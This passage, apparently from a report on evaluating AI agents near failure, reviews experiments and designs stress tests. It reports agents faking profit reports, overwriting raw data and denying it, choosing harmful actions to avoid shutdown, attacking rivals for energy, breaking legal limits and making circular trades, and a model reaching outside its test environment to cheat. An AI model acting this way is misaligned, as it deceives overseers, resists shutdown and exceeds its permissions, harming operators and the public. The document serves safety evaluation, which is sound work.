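Diversifying across models might seem to solve the problem, but models from different companies can still make similar choices. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and measured how closely the remainders moved together. If N models have remainders with variance σ² and an average correlation of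 ρ, the variance of their average is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of models grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so averaging over even a very large number of such models removes only about as much of this variation as averaging over two independent ones.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, but whether two models had the same provider did not predict it. The study's 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be.

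Whether acting alike is harmful depends on the information the agents share. Ross and colleagues simulated a market of traders who bought and sold at random, and replaced some or all of them with language models. The more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. They then gave every agent the same commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline.

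The commentary included an instruction, so the experiment partly measures how readily the models follow instructions in what they read. The experiment also didn't bring the traders close to bankruptcy. It supports the claim that a shared source can turn many agents in the same direction at once, but it doesn't show that a survival constraint would do so.

Shared selling habits can have a similar effect without false information. In a simulation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

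There is also evidence that agents may not switch together. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites experiments by the US Federal Reserve in which language-model agents followed the crowd less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. It also reports that none of the studies it reviewed had applied standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents, or recorded coordination between agents at different firms. How often real agents switch together is therefore unknown.

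### What to find out about the other agents

An assessor can first calculate how many other agents would have to leave before leaving became this agent's best action. This doesn't require predicting anyone's behaviour. In the fund experiment, the threshold is 24 of the other 29 agents when θ is 0.65, but only 14 when θ is 0.55. The assessor can then ask whether that many could leave before the agent had time to respond, and whether the agent would see them leave.

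Shared limits are the easiest to check, because operators usually write them down. The assessor needs to know the balance or price at which each agent must sell, and how far one agent's sale would move the others towards that point. Limits that differ may still be too close together, as in the example of the ten agents. A common lender or broker can also create a shared limit if it demands repayment from all its customers at once.

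The assessor should list the data feeds that several agents read and find out whether each agent can check them independently. The assessor can then test the agents by putting the same false report into every agent's feed and counting how many act on it.

The assessor should run the agents through the same situations near their floors and record how often they leave together, as well as how often each one leaves. A list of vendors is not enough to establish whether the agents' models are independent, and neither are the individual results. For example, 20 agents could each leave in 10% of tests whether they decide independently or always decide alike. If they decide independently, at least half of them will leave together in about seven tests in a million. If they always decide alike, all 20 will leave together in 10% of tests.

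These group tests should include copies of the same agent, mixtures of different models, and several wordings of the prompt. They should run for several rounds so that agents can react to earlier exits. If the other agents belong to other firms, the assessor may be unable to test them. The model's vendor or the broker may be able to say how many other customers use the same model, instructions and limits. If neither will say, the assessor should calculate what would happen to the agent if all the others left first.

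## What language-model agents have done when failure was close

Researchers have threatened language-model agents with dismissal and shutdown, starved them of energy in simulations and set them targets they could not meet legally. Some agents lied, attacked one another or broke rules, while others under the same pressure did not. Most of the experiments compared only a few conditions, so although they show that pressure can change an agent's behaviour, they seldom show where the change begins or how abrupt it is.

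### A financial manager facing dismissal

The prompt that Lu and colleagues gave their financial managers threatened dismissal after consecutive losses. A note labelled as a secret added that the board would compare the report with the raw data, but that "no one will monitor your operation on the raw data". The model could also edit the data files, so it had a motive to fake a profit, a way to do it and an assurance that nobody would notice.

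The four models reacted differently once the losses began:

| Share of reports faked | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loss-making year | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Third | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from five runs, so 40% means two runs and 80% means four. Two faked reports in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%, and four are compatible with anywhere from 28% to 99%. The differences between the models could easily be due to chance.

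The prompt threatened dismissal only after consecutive losses, so an honest report of the first loss would not have led to dismissal. Three of the models still faked some reports that year. They may have accounted for the risk of a second loss, or they may have reacted to the word "loss" without applying the rule. Only GLM-4.5 waited until a second loss to fake reports. All five years took place in one conversation, so a model's earlier actions may have affected its later ones.

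The study's main weakness is that it had no control in which the company lost money but the model faced no threat. It compares only profits and losses under the same threat. A model might fake a profit to avoid dismissal, to please the board, or because the secret note reads like an invitation. The models' written reasoning does point to dismissal. Gemini's included "I had to, or I would have been decommissioned". But that threat was already in the prompt, so the line is limited evidence of what the model would do without it.

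Some of the conduct is worrying whatever caused it. Qwen3 overwrote the raw data every time it faked a report, so a board that compared the two would have found no discrepancy. When the researchers asked about the changes, GLM-4.5 admitted them and the other three models denied having made any. The researchers then added a warning that unfair conduct would also lead to dismissal. GLM-4.5 stopped faking reports, but Gemini still faked them in all five repeats, DeepSeek in four and Qwen3 in one. The secret note may have weakened the warning, since a penalty for cheating is little deterrent when nobody is expected to look.

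### A thousand dilemmas and an "inner thought"

Lu and colleagues also wrote a larger test, SurvivalBench, with 1,000 cases. Each combines a field such as healthcare, a role for the AI and a crisis such as the bankruptcy of its host organisation. The model must choose between a lawful action that may lead to its shutdown and a harmful one that keeps it running. They ran 20 models through the cases three times.

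The prompt asks for two answers. One gives the "superficial thoughts" that users will see, and the other gives "true inner thoughts" that nobody will ever know. For many models the two answers differ enormously:

| Model | Harmful choice in the answer for users | Harmful choice in the "inner thought" | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0% |
| Grok-4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
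| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 10.9% | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% | 0% |

Eight of the 20 models made the harmful choice in more than half of their inner thoughts. Lu and colleagues conclude that such models often hide risky intentions behind harmless answers.

A less alarming explanation is that the inner thought is role-play. The model writes both thoughts in the same response, and the researchers read both. Asking for a public thought and a secret one, in a story about an AI facing shutdown, implies that the two should differ, and the obvious way to complete the story is to write a character with something to hide. The inner thought may therefore be a poor guide to what the model would do with real tools.

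Some of the study's results support this reading. When the researchers asked three small models for a single choice, with no inner thought, the rate of harmful choices fell from 25.8% to 8.2% for Qwen3-8B, from 45.9% to 4.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 14.0% to 6.3% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-30B-Thinking made more harmful choices in public than in secret, the reverse of the expected pattern. Only 44% of Grok-4's harmful inner choices followed reasoning that also favoured the harmful option. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model's reasoning can fail to reveal its intentions, but the same result would also be expected if Grok-4 made up the inner thought as it wrote it. The figure was about 90% for GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, however, so role-play without matching reasoning cannot explain every model's results.

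The cases also favour the harmful choice. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write them, with instructions to leave out the bad consequences of the harmful option and to stress that nobody was likely to detect it. They also told it to end each role description by noting how much the AI's work had benefited society. A model could conclude from this that staying in operation does more good than harm.

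In a follow-up with 50 cases, the researchers removed the two options and let five models propose their own actions. Between 70% and 94% of the responses were harmful, so the models could propose harmful actions without being given any options. But the researchers still prompted the models for both kinds of thought, so the result does not rule out role-play.

The single-choice rates of 4–8% are therefore more useful to an assessor, although they cover only small models. They also change easily with the prompt. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 8.2% to 46.4% after the addition of a passage about the importance of the mission, which told the model that shutdown would make it a "useless entity". The passage combined loyalty to the task with fear of shutdown, so the test can't show how much each contributed to the increase.

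SurvivalBench measures how often models make a harmful choice in one kind of emergency. It doesn't test the same cases with a weaker threat or with no threat, so its results can't support any claim that the models' behaviour changes abruptly.

### Pressure in many small steps

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a more graded test. Each scenario gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool is safe. The instructions warn the agent against the other and describe the damage it would do. But the safe tool returns an error even when the agent calls it correctly. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

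The researchers then add six kinds of pressure, including lack of time, financial stakes, scarce resources and threats to the agent's continuation. Each kind has 55 levels of intensity, spread over several components. Combining 979 scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.

Of the four models the researchers single out, OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, at a rate of 79.0% under pressure. All four used it more often as the pressure increased, though the rate rose at a different pace for each model.

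This is better evidence of a graded response than a comparison of two conditions would be. But the levels of intensity are different wordings with no natural unit, so nobody can say that one is twice as close to shutdown as another. A steep section of the curve might only mean that the wording became much harsher at that point.

Averaging across scenarios can also hide jumps. If an agent switched tools abruptly in every scenario, but at a different level of pressure in each, the average would still rise smoothly. To find a jump, a researcher would need to run a single scenario many times at neighbouring levels of pressure.

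Because the safe tool is broken, the agent also has no permitted way to succeed, like the investor at wealth 88 in the worked example. The results therefore describe agents that must either break a rule or fail, and may overstate the danger from an agent that is under pressure but can still succeed within the rules.

When Sehwag and colleagues gave a harmful tool an innocent name, o4-mini's rate of using it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same.

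### A target that moved out of reach

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) reports the most sudden change in any of these experiments. In one task, an agent manages a portfolio and must meet a return target without putting more than a permitted share into a single risky asset. In another, it sets wages and must meet a labour-cost target without paying less than the legal minimum. Each run has 30 periods, and the agent remembers earlier periods. The target becomes harder to meet after period 10 and again after period 20, except in a control group, which keeps its first target throughout.

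The control group never broke either rule, and the other group broke neither in the first ten periods. The table shows how often the other group broke the rules after that, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Portfolio limit, periods 11–20 | Portfolio limit, periods 21–30 | Minimum wage, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93.3% | 46.7% |
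| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 76.7% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |

No model paid an illegal wage in periods 11–20. In the last ten periods the cost target was 2,200 yuan a month per worker, below the legal minimum of 2,320, so an agent could meet it only by breaking the law.

The two groups differed only in their targets, so the study shows that the harder targets caused the violations. The financial-manager experiment lacked this kind of control. Ling and colleagues call the change abrupt, but they also point out that the target itself moved in steps. In the portfolio task, it went from a level that a permitted trade could reach to one that no permitted trade could reach, with no levels in between.

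A jump at that point would not be surprising, because an agent that puts the target first has a reason to break the limit only when it cannot meet the target lawfully. But agents might accept a small miss and break the limit only when the gap is large, in which case violations would increase gradually. To tell these possibilities apart, Ling and colleagues would have needed to test targets just above and just below the highest lawful return.

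Many of the agents also did not follow a fixed rule. GPT-5.4-mini broke the wage law in two-thirds of its decisions in the last phase, and its three runs had similar overall rates, so each run must have contained both legal and illegal wages even though the target stayed the same throughout the phase. For such an agent, the probability of a violation changed between the tested targets, and the change may have been steep or gradual. Qwen3-Max broke the portfolio limit less often after the second increase than after the first, so a harder target did not always mean more violations.

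GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the portfolio limit in nearly every decision once the target was out of reach, but never paid an illegal wage. An assessor could not have predicted either result from the other. A test of single decisions would also have missed the problem, because both models exceeded the limit only 2% of the time in separate portfolio cases that set a return target but did not ask them to break the limit.

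A missed target did not end the run, so the agents were not under a survival constraint. An operator who replaces agents for missing their targets would impose one. The experiment doesn't show whether that would lead to more violations, since seven of the eight models had already reached 90% or more without it.

### Agents that could run out of energy or money

Other experiments gave agents a budget that could run out. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* put eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that gather food. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and it died when it had none left. The prompt described the world and the possible actions but set no goal.

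In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Either could share energy, or kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials for each model. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%, which would be a drop from five attacks to one. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did not change. The results therefore depend on both the danger and how real the model thinks it is.

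All the trials began at the same level of scarcity, so we can't tell from them at what energy level an agent becomes willing to attack. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes attacked in a larger simulation with food and up to 60 agents. Attacks therefore did not require general scarcity, although an individual attacker may have been short of energy.

In the treasure task, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed the order to fetch the treasure when the path was safe. When the path crossed lethal poison, they obeyed in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time in both conditions. The researchers did not test a path with a lower risk of death, so the first three models' obedience could fall either abruptly or gradually as the risk rises.

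*Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs's simulated vending business, has a more realistic failure condition because unpaid fees eventually end the run. Its best-known failures came on suddenly during a run. Systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend* reports that every model's results varied widely and that some runs fell into "catastrophic cycles" after the model misread the state of its business. In one such run, the agent tried to contact the FBI. A test that varied only the agent's balance could miss these failures.

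Poor decisions can also bring an agent closer to its floor without any change of policy. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shopkeeper sold metal cubes for less than they cost because it had not looked up the price, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The agent made these mistakes while running the shop normally, and they look more like incompetence than a response to danger. Someone who saw only the shop's financial records might still mistake the losses for gambling or the made-up account for fraud.

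An agent can also become cautious for reasons other than danger. *CEO-Bench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated company, describes how Claude Opus 4.8 experimented widely at first and became more passive after building up cash reserves. Claude Opus 4.7 settled much earlier into spending less and waiting. These descriptions come from memos the agents wrote during their runs, and the paper does not compare the same agent at different balances. Even so, they are a reason not to assume that every cautious agent is reacting to the risk of bankruptcy.

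### A price on avoiding harm

Researchers can also measure how much of its budget an agent will use to avoid doing harm. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drive tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocks the way, the model must choose between driving over it, which uses no extra fuel, going around it, which uses a little, and leaving the pasture, which uses somewhat more. In the main version, the instructions list moral conduct as one of three things that count towards the score, but don't mention animals.

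At the standard fuel penalty of 2 units, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals it met, and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. Almost none of the models hit rocks, which used up 10 units of fuel and damaged the tractor, so they took the penalties into account.

Brazilek and colleagues then varied the price of going around an animal for six models, with 30 work shifts at each price. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when going around cost 1 unit and 38.7% when it cost 8. The increase looked roughly linear, and raising the price from 2 to 8 units about doubled the rate. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose by about 4 percentage points, but it still spared 95% of the animals at the highest price. GPT-5 mini's rate hardly changed.

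The death rates of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose overall, but sometimes fell when the price increased. The researchers suggest that these models may have thresholds or that the test was too insensitive, and say they would need more runs to tell which. Three identical runs of Gemini on the same day gave rates of 38.7%, 40.3% and 45.1%, so a dip of a few percentage points could easily be noise.

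The Sonnet 5 result is the best evidence in these studies that an agent's conduct can change gradually with pressure rather than abruptly. However, the pressure came from the amount of fuel needed to avoid harm, not from how little fuel was left. Each tractor had enough fuel to finish the harvest while going around every animal, and none ran out. In one example the tank held 208 units, and even the detour that needed the most fuel used less than 4% of that. A model that uses 8 units from a full tank to avoid an animal might refuse to use 2 from a nearly empty one. To find out, a researcher would have to keep the fuel needed for a detour fixed and lower the amount in the tank until a detour could leave the tractor stranded.

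The instructions affected the models' behaviour more than the price did. When the researchers removed four points about how to drive, none of which mentioned animals, Sonnet 5's rate at the standard price fell from about 18% to 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to 4%. Restoring any one of the points reversed only a small part of Gemini's drop, and filler of the same length reversed almost none of it. Together, the four points seem to have made the models reason more as operators of a machine and less as moral agents. Assessors who compare two levels of scarcity therefore need to keep the rest of the prompt identical, or they could mistake the effect of a routine edit for an effect of scarcity.

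### Misconduct by agents that were not in danger

If fear of failure caused the misconduct in these studies, agents in comfortable positions should behave well. Several did not.

In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents run coffee businesses that trade with one another. In one experiment, two roasters each had a revenue target of $20,000. On the first day, the roaster run by GPT-6 Astra proposed that they sell each other their starting stocks of 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, with 90 days to pay. Each would record $30,000 of revenue and still have coffee to sell and cash to spend, but neither business would be better off.

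When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, the two agents made a trade of this kind in every run. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target and always declined. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most runs. Two GPT-6 Astra agents also made circular trades when their target was $8,000 of net income, under accounting rules that did not revalue their stock at the end of the period. The target was enough to prompt the first proposal, which came on the first day, before the business could get into trouble.

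The portfolio cases in the study by Ling and colleagues support the same conclusion. When given a return target but not asked to break the rules, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded the position limit in 92% of its decisions and Qwen2.5-7B in 94%. Neither model complied when a user openly asked for the same violation, so an assessor who tested only harmful requests would have found no violations of this rule.

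In *HarvestBench*, six reasoning models had fuel to spare but still drove over at least 84% of the animals once the instructions no longer mentioned morality. They also took corn from a neighbour's field, whether or not the instructions mentioned morality.

Andon Labs has seen misconduct between competing businesses. In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, its founders discussed AI agents that formed price cartels. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Andon Labs found Claude Mythos "substantially more aggressive" in business than earlier Anthropic models. Neither account connects the conduct to a shortage of money, and a cartel raises profits for successful businesses as well as failing ones.

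Results from *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without the required approvals, seem to fit the survival account better, but they have other possible explanations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which performed well, had no punished violations. The weaker MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650. Each violation cost about $2,280, so the fines would have made an agent poorer even if a shortage of cash never led it to break rules. Less capable models may also both earn less and overlook more rules. Separating these explanations would require data on each agent's cash just before each violation.

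To measure how the threat of failure affects an agent's misconduct, we have to compare its misconduct near failure with its misconduct when it is secure. If an agent fakes 70% of its reports when it is close to dismissal and 60% when its position is secure, the threat accounts for 10 percentage points, and the agent would still fake 60% of its reports if the threat were removed.

### How the experiments compare

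The table lists what each experiment varied and its results. The percentages measure different kinds of behaviour, so they are not comparable between rows.

| Experiment | What varied | Amount of testing | Models | Change observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, financial manager | Profit, then one, two and three years of losses | 5 runs per model | 4 | Faked reports went from 0% to 35%, 50% and 70% |
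| Lu and colleagues, SurvivalBench | The threat was always present | 1,000 cases, 3 times each | 20 | No comparison of threat levels |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 55 levels for each of six kinds of pressure | 5,874 tasks | Include o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Average rate rose with intensity |
| Ling and colleagues, portfolio task | Three targets, and a control with a fixed one | 3 runs of 30 periods per model | 8 | Violations went from 0% to 87.5%, then 84% |
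| *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, attack test | One starting level of energy, two wordings | Apparently 6 trials per model and wording | 8 | No comparison of energy levels |
| Brazilek and colleagues, price test | At least four prices for avoiding harm | 30 shifts per price | 6 | Gradual rise in Sonnet 5, unclear in several others |

None of these experiments establishes a true jump. The portfolio task had the largest change between neighbouring conditions, but those conditions were far apart. In the two experiments with more levels, the increases were mostly gradual. One increase was in an average over many scenarios, and the other was in a price that never threatened the agent's survival.

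Unlike Jarne Ornia and colleagues in their coin test, the researchers also did not calculate the best action at each level of pressure. Without that calculation, it is hard to tell why an agent's behaviour doesn't change. The agent may be following a rule it will not break under any pressure, it may have failed to notice the danger, or the pressure may have been too weak to make another action better.

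In most of these experiments, the differences between models were far larger than the change in most models from one level of pressure to the next. Under the same target, GPT-5.4 never paid an illegal wage and Qwen3-Max always did. Many of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. Their failure rates are a poor guide to how a newer agent will behave, but researchers can rerun the tasks on that agent.

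The experiments did not test the situation in *Project Vend*, where an agent's money can fall gradually towards the minimum it needs to keep operating. The published results do not show how often an agent lies, breaks a rule or gambles recklessly at each level as its balance falls.

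## Designing a test that moves an agent towards its constraint

To find out how often a particular agent misbehaves at each balance, an assessor has to measure it, and waiting for the agent to lose money is slow. If one run in 50 drifts down to $100 unaided, collecting 50 runs at that balance takes about 2,500 runs. An assessor who controls the simulation can start the agent at $100 instead.

### Setting up the runs

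The assessor should first list everything that can end the agent's activity. For a shop agent, the list might include a negative balance, dismissal after a bad quarter, a cap on the agent's computing costs, and a payment company closing its account. Code and contracts often contain stopping rules that the agent's instructions leave out. For each rule, the assessor should note what the operator has told the agent about it and whether the agent can see how close it is to the limit.

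The simulated task then needs separate settings for the budget, the time left and the stated threat. In ordinary use these change together, because an agent that is short of money has usually been running for a while and has often received warnings. *PropensityBench* began each run without pressure, then sent up to 12 increasingly severe messages in the same conversation, stopping if the agent used the harmful tool. An agent that received the eighth message had already read seven others, so the effect of severity is mixed with the effects of time and repetition.

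Repetition alone can greatly raise the share of scenarios in which an agent uses a harmful tool at least once. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the harmful tool in 3.7% of scenarios without pressure and in 77.8% by the end of the sequence. With thirteen independent chances of 3.7% each, it would have used the tool at least once in 39% of scenarios. The pressure clearly had an effect, but the 77.8% figure overstates it.

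The same benchmark includes messages that put the agent's risk of being replaced at levels from 1–10% to 85–99%. A tester can vary that probability while holding the balance and the time left fixed. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) instead has a second model rewrite prompts to combine several sources of stress, such as urgency and conflicting interests. Combined prompts can reveal interactions, but a tester who uses only those cannot tell which source of stress caused a change.

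Starting runs directly at a low balance also has a drawback, because an agent that starts at $50 has no record of failed sales or unpaid bills. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) distinguishes pressure stated in the prompt from pressure that builds up as an agent works, and argues that two agents using the same model can face very different pressure because of their histories. The assessor should therefore add a smaller set of runs in which the agent loses the money during the run, and compare the two sets at the same balance.

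Before running anything, the assessor should decide what to record:

- risk taken, such as the share of the balance the agent spends on one order
- rule-breaking, with a definition precise enough for software to count it
- honesty, by comparing the agent's reports with the simulator's own accounts
- requests for help, which the agent can make only if the test gives it a working way to contact someone

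Asking the agent what it would do is no substitute for running the test. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time on average, but under pressure they used those tools in 46.9% of scenarios.

### An example with eleven balances

Suppose an agent has ten more days to run a shop, and its operator will stop it if its balance falls below zero. It pays $20 a day in fees and earns about $10 a day from honest sales, so it needs a starting balance of about $100 to last the ten days. It can also charge customers for a warranty that doesn't exist, which counts as the harmful action.

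A calculation of where the agent's best action changes would put the likely switch near $100. The assessor chooses five balances within $20 of that figure, four comfortable ones above and two below at which honest sales have no realistic chance of keeping the shop open. Testing should continue well past the predicted switch, because an agent may behave differently again once nothing it does can save it. The assessor runs the agent 50 times at each balance, in random order so that a change to the model during testing doesn't look like an effect of money. These are the invented results:

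| Starting balance | Runs with a harmful action, out of 50 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 | 2% |
| $300 | 0 | 0% |
| $200 | 2 | 4% |
| $150 | 1 | 2% |
| $120 | 2 | 4% |
| $110 | 7 | 14% |
| $100 | 9 | 18% |
| $90 | 16 | 32% |
| $80 | 17 | 34% |
| $50 | 21 | 42% |
| $20 | 19 | 38% |

Each rate is an estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

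Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. At $100, p is 0.18 and n is 50, which gives 0.203 ± 0.105, or a range from 10% to 31%. The measured rates at $110 and $90 both lie inside or close to that range, so 50 runs are too few to distinguish neighbouring balances reliably. Halving the width of the interval would take about 200 runs. The measured rate of zero at $300 is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

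The assessor can learn more by fitting a curve to all 550 runs. A step curve has one rate above some balance and another below it. The best one here changes between $120 and $110, with a rate of 2.4% above and 29.7% below. A smooth curve can take this form:

rate = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^((b − m)/s))

In this formula, b is the balance, L is the rate at high balances, U is the rate at low balances, m is the midpoint of the change and s is its width. The best fit has L near 2%, U near 40%, m near $100 and s near $9.

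The smooth curve comes within about 3 percentage points of every measured rate. The step is off by 16 percentage points at $110 and by 12 at both $100 and $50, because it uses a single rate for all six of the lower balances. The results are about 2,000 times as likely under the best smooth curve as under the best step. The smooth curve has four adjustable parameters and the step has three, which helps the curve fit the data. But the curve still scores about 13 points better on the Akaike information criterion, a common measure that penalises extra parameters. Statisticians usually treat a gap of more than 10 as strong evidence for the better-scoring model.

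So this agent's behaviour changes steeply but without a jump. Most of the rise happens between $120 and $80, a range the agent would cross in four days at a net loss of $10 a day.

If the assessor had tested only balances of $500 and $20, the results would have been 2% and 38%. That difference is too large to be chance, but it would fit either a straight line or a step at any balance in between. A straight line would put the rate at $150 at 28%, whereas the full test found 2%.

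Testing more balances can narrow the range in which the rate changes, but it can't prove that the rate jumps. Suppose the rate had been 2% at every balance tested down to $110 and 40% at every balance tested from $100 down. The assessor could conclude only that the change happens somewhere between $110 and $100, and could test $102, $104 and so on if a narrower range mattered. If the test uses several versions of the shop, the assessor should plot a separate curve for each, because averaging them could hide a jump.

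### Lowering the budget and then restoring it

An agent that has been close to bankruptcy may not return to its earlier behaviour when its balance recovers. This would be hysteresis, where behaviour depends on how the balance reached its current level as well as on the level itself. Separate runs at fixed starting balances cannot detect it.

Wu and Huang (2026), in *CrystalMem*, studied hysteresis in a different resource. They cut an agent's memory storage to 25% of its original size in three steps and restored it in three more. With four existing ways of managing memory, performance recovered to only 71–89% of its original level, because the agent had deleted or compressed information that it could not rebuild. Wu and Huang measured the area between the path down and the path back up, and the deficit that remained at the end. A tester can do the same with the rate of harmful actions. Suppose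 the shop agent's balance goes from $200 to $50 and back within each run:

| Balance | Rate on the way down | Rate on the way back up |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4% | 10% |
| $150 | 2% | 14% |
| $100 | 18% | 30% |
| $50 | 42% | |

Dividing the area between the two paths by the $150 range gives an average gap of 9 percentage points. The rate after full recovery is 6 points higher than at the start. With 50 runs, that is five runs rather than two, which could easily be chance, so the test would need several hundred runs to establish a lasting effect of that size. Wu and Huang also divide the area by the starting level. That works for performance, which starts high, but a harmful rate may start near zero, and dividing by it would make the result meaningless.

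A gap of this kind has at least two possible causes. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited an agent's description of itself and later restored the original. The agent's responses stayed almost as far from their starting point as they had been before the restoration. The memories it accumulated in between might explain this, but so might a general sensitivity of language models to any change in their context. The assessor therefore needs comparison runs of the same length in which the balance stays at $200. If the harmful rate rises in those runs too, at least part of the gap comes from the length of the run.

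If a language model's behaviour shows hysteresis, the most likely cause is the text of its earlier steps. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), a simulated user repeatedly pressed models to accept a wrong answer, then withdrew the pressure. Across 14 combinations of seven models and two question sets, retractions, instructions to start afresh and self-checks restored the original behaviour in only two or three, whereas removing the conversation restored it in all 14. The pressure came from false claims rather than a shortage of money, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models or in agents short of money. A tester can still use the same method by restoring the agent's balance, deleting the record of the bad period in half of the runs, and checking whether the harmful rate falls in that half.

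### Separating scarcity from other causes

In the shop example, an agent with $50 is losing money and also faces being stopped. Either might lead it to cheat. The financial-manager experiment by Lu and colleagues had no control to separate the two.

Separating the effect of losses from the effect of the threat requires two more conditions. In the losses-only condition, the balance is $50 but the operator promises to cover any deficit and keep the agent running. In the threat-only condition, the balance is $500 but the operator announces that it may well replace the agent for unrelated reasons. Suppose the agent cheats in 42% of runs in the main test at $50, 30% in the losses-only condition and 2% in the threat-only condition. Most of its cheating would then be a response to losing money, and the threat would add about 12 percentage points to the rate at $50. Detecting a difference of that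 size with 80% probability takes roughly 250 runs in each condition, five times as many as the original sweep used at each balance.

The third control keeps the scarcity but removes the harmful option, in this case by taking warranties out of the shop. It shows what else the agent does when money is short. The agent might cut its orders, ask for help, take larger risks or find a way to cheat that the designer had not considered. This control also helps to distinguish cheating from error. If the agent makes more invoice mistakes at $50 even when it has nothing to gain from them, some of the charges in the main test were probably mistakes too.

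The fourth control gives the agent plenty of money and a task that it cannot complete honestly, such as a sales target higher than the number of customers. An agent that cheats here is responding to the impossible task rather than to bankruptcy. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accidentally ran this control when it misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that no legitimate solution existed. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach the institute's systems. A low balance often makes a task impossible as well as bringing the agent close to bankruptcy, so without this control researchers can mistake a response to one for a response to the other.

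### Searching for combinations that a grid misses

Eleven balances, five amounts of time left and four levels of threat make 220 combinations, and running each one 50 times takes 11,000 runs. The order of events can matter too. If each of ten days brings one of four events, such as a late payment or a refund request, there are about a million possible sequences. Assessors can't test them all, so they have to search for the dangerous ones.

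Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for starting conditions that made agents trained by reinforcement learning fail. One agent controlled a simulated human body that was supposed to stay standing. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing gave almost no information about when it would fall. Weaker versions from earlier in its training fell far more often, so the researchers used records of those failures to train a separate program to predict the chance of failure from the starting position. They then repeatedly drew many random starting positions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

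Using failures from earlier in an agent's training to choose test situations led to a fall after a median of 33 episodes, about 3,100 times faster than random testing. In a driving simulator, the method was about 198 times faster. For a language-model agent, failures from an older or cheaper model could be used instead. The method depends on the weaker agent failing in similar situations to the one under test, which is less certain for two different language models than for two stages of one program's training.

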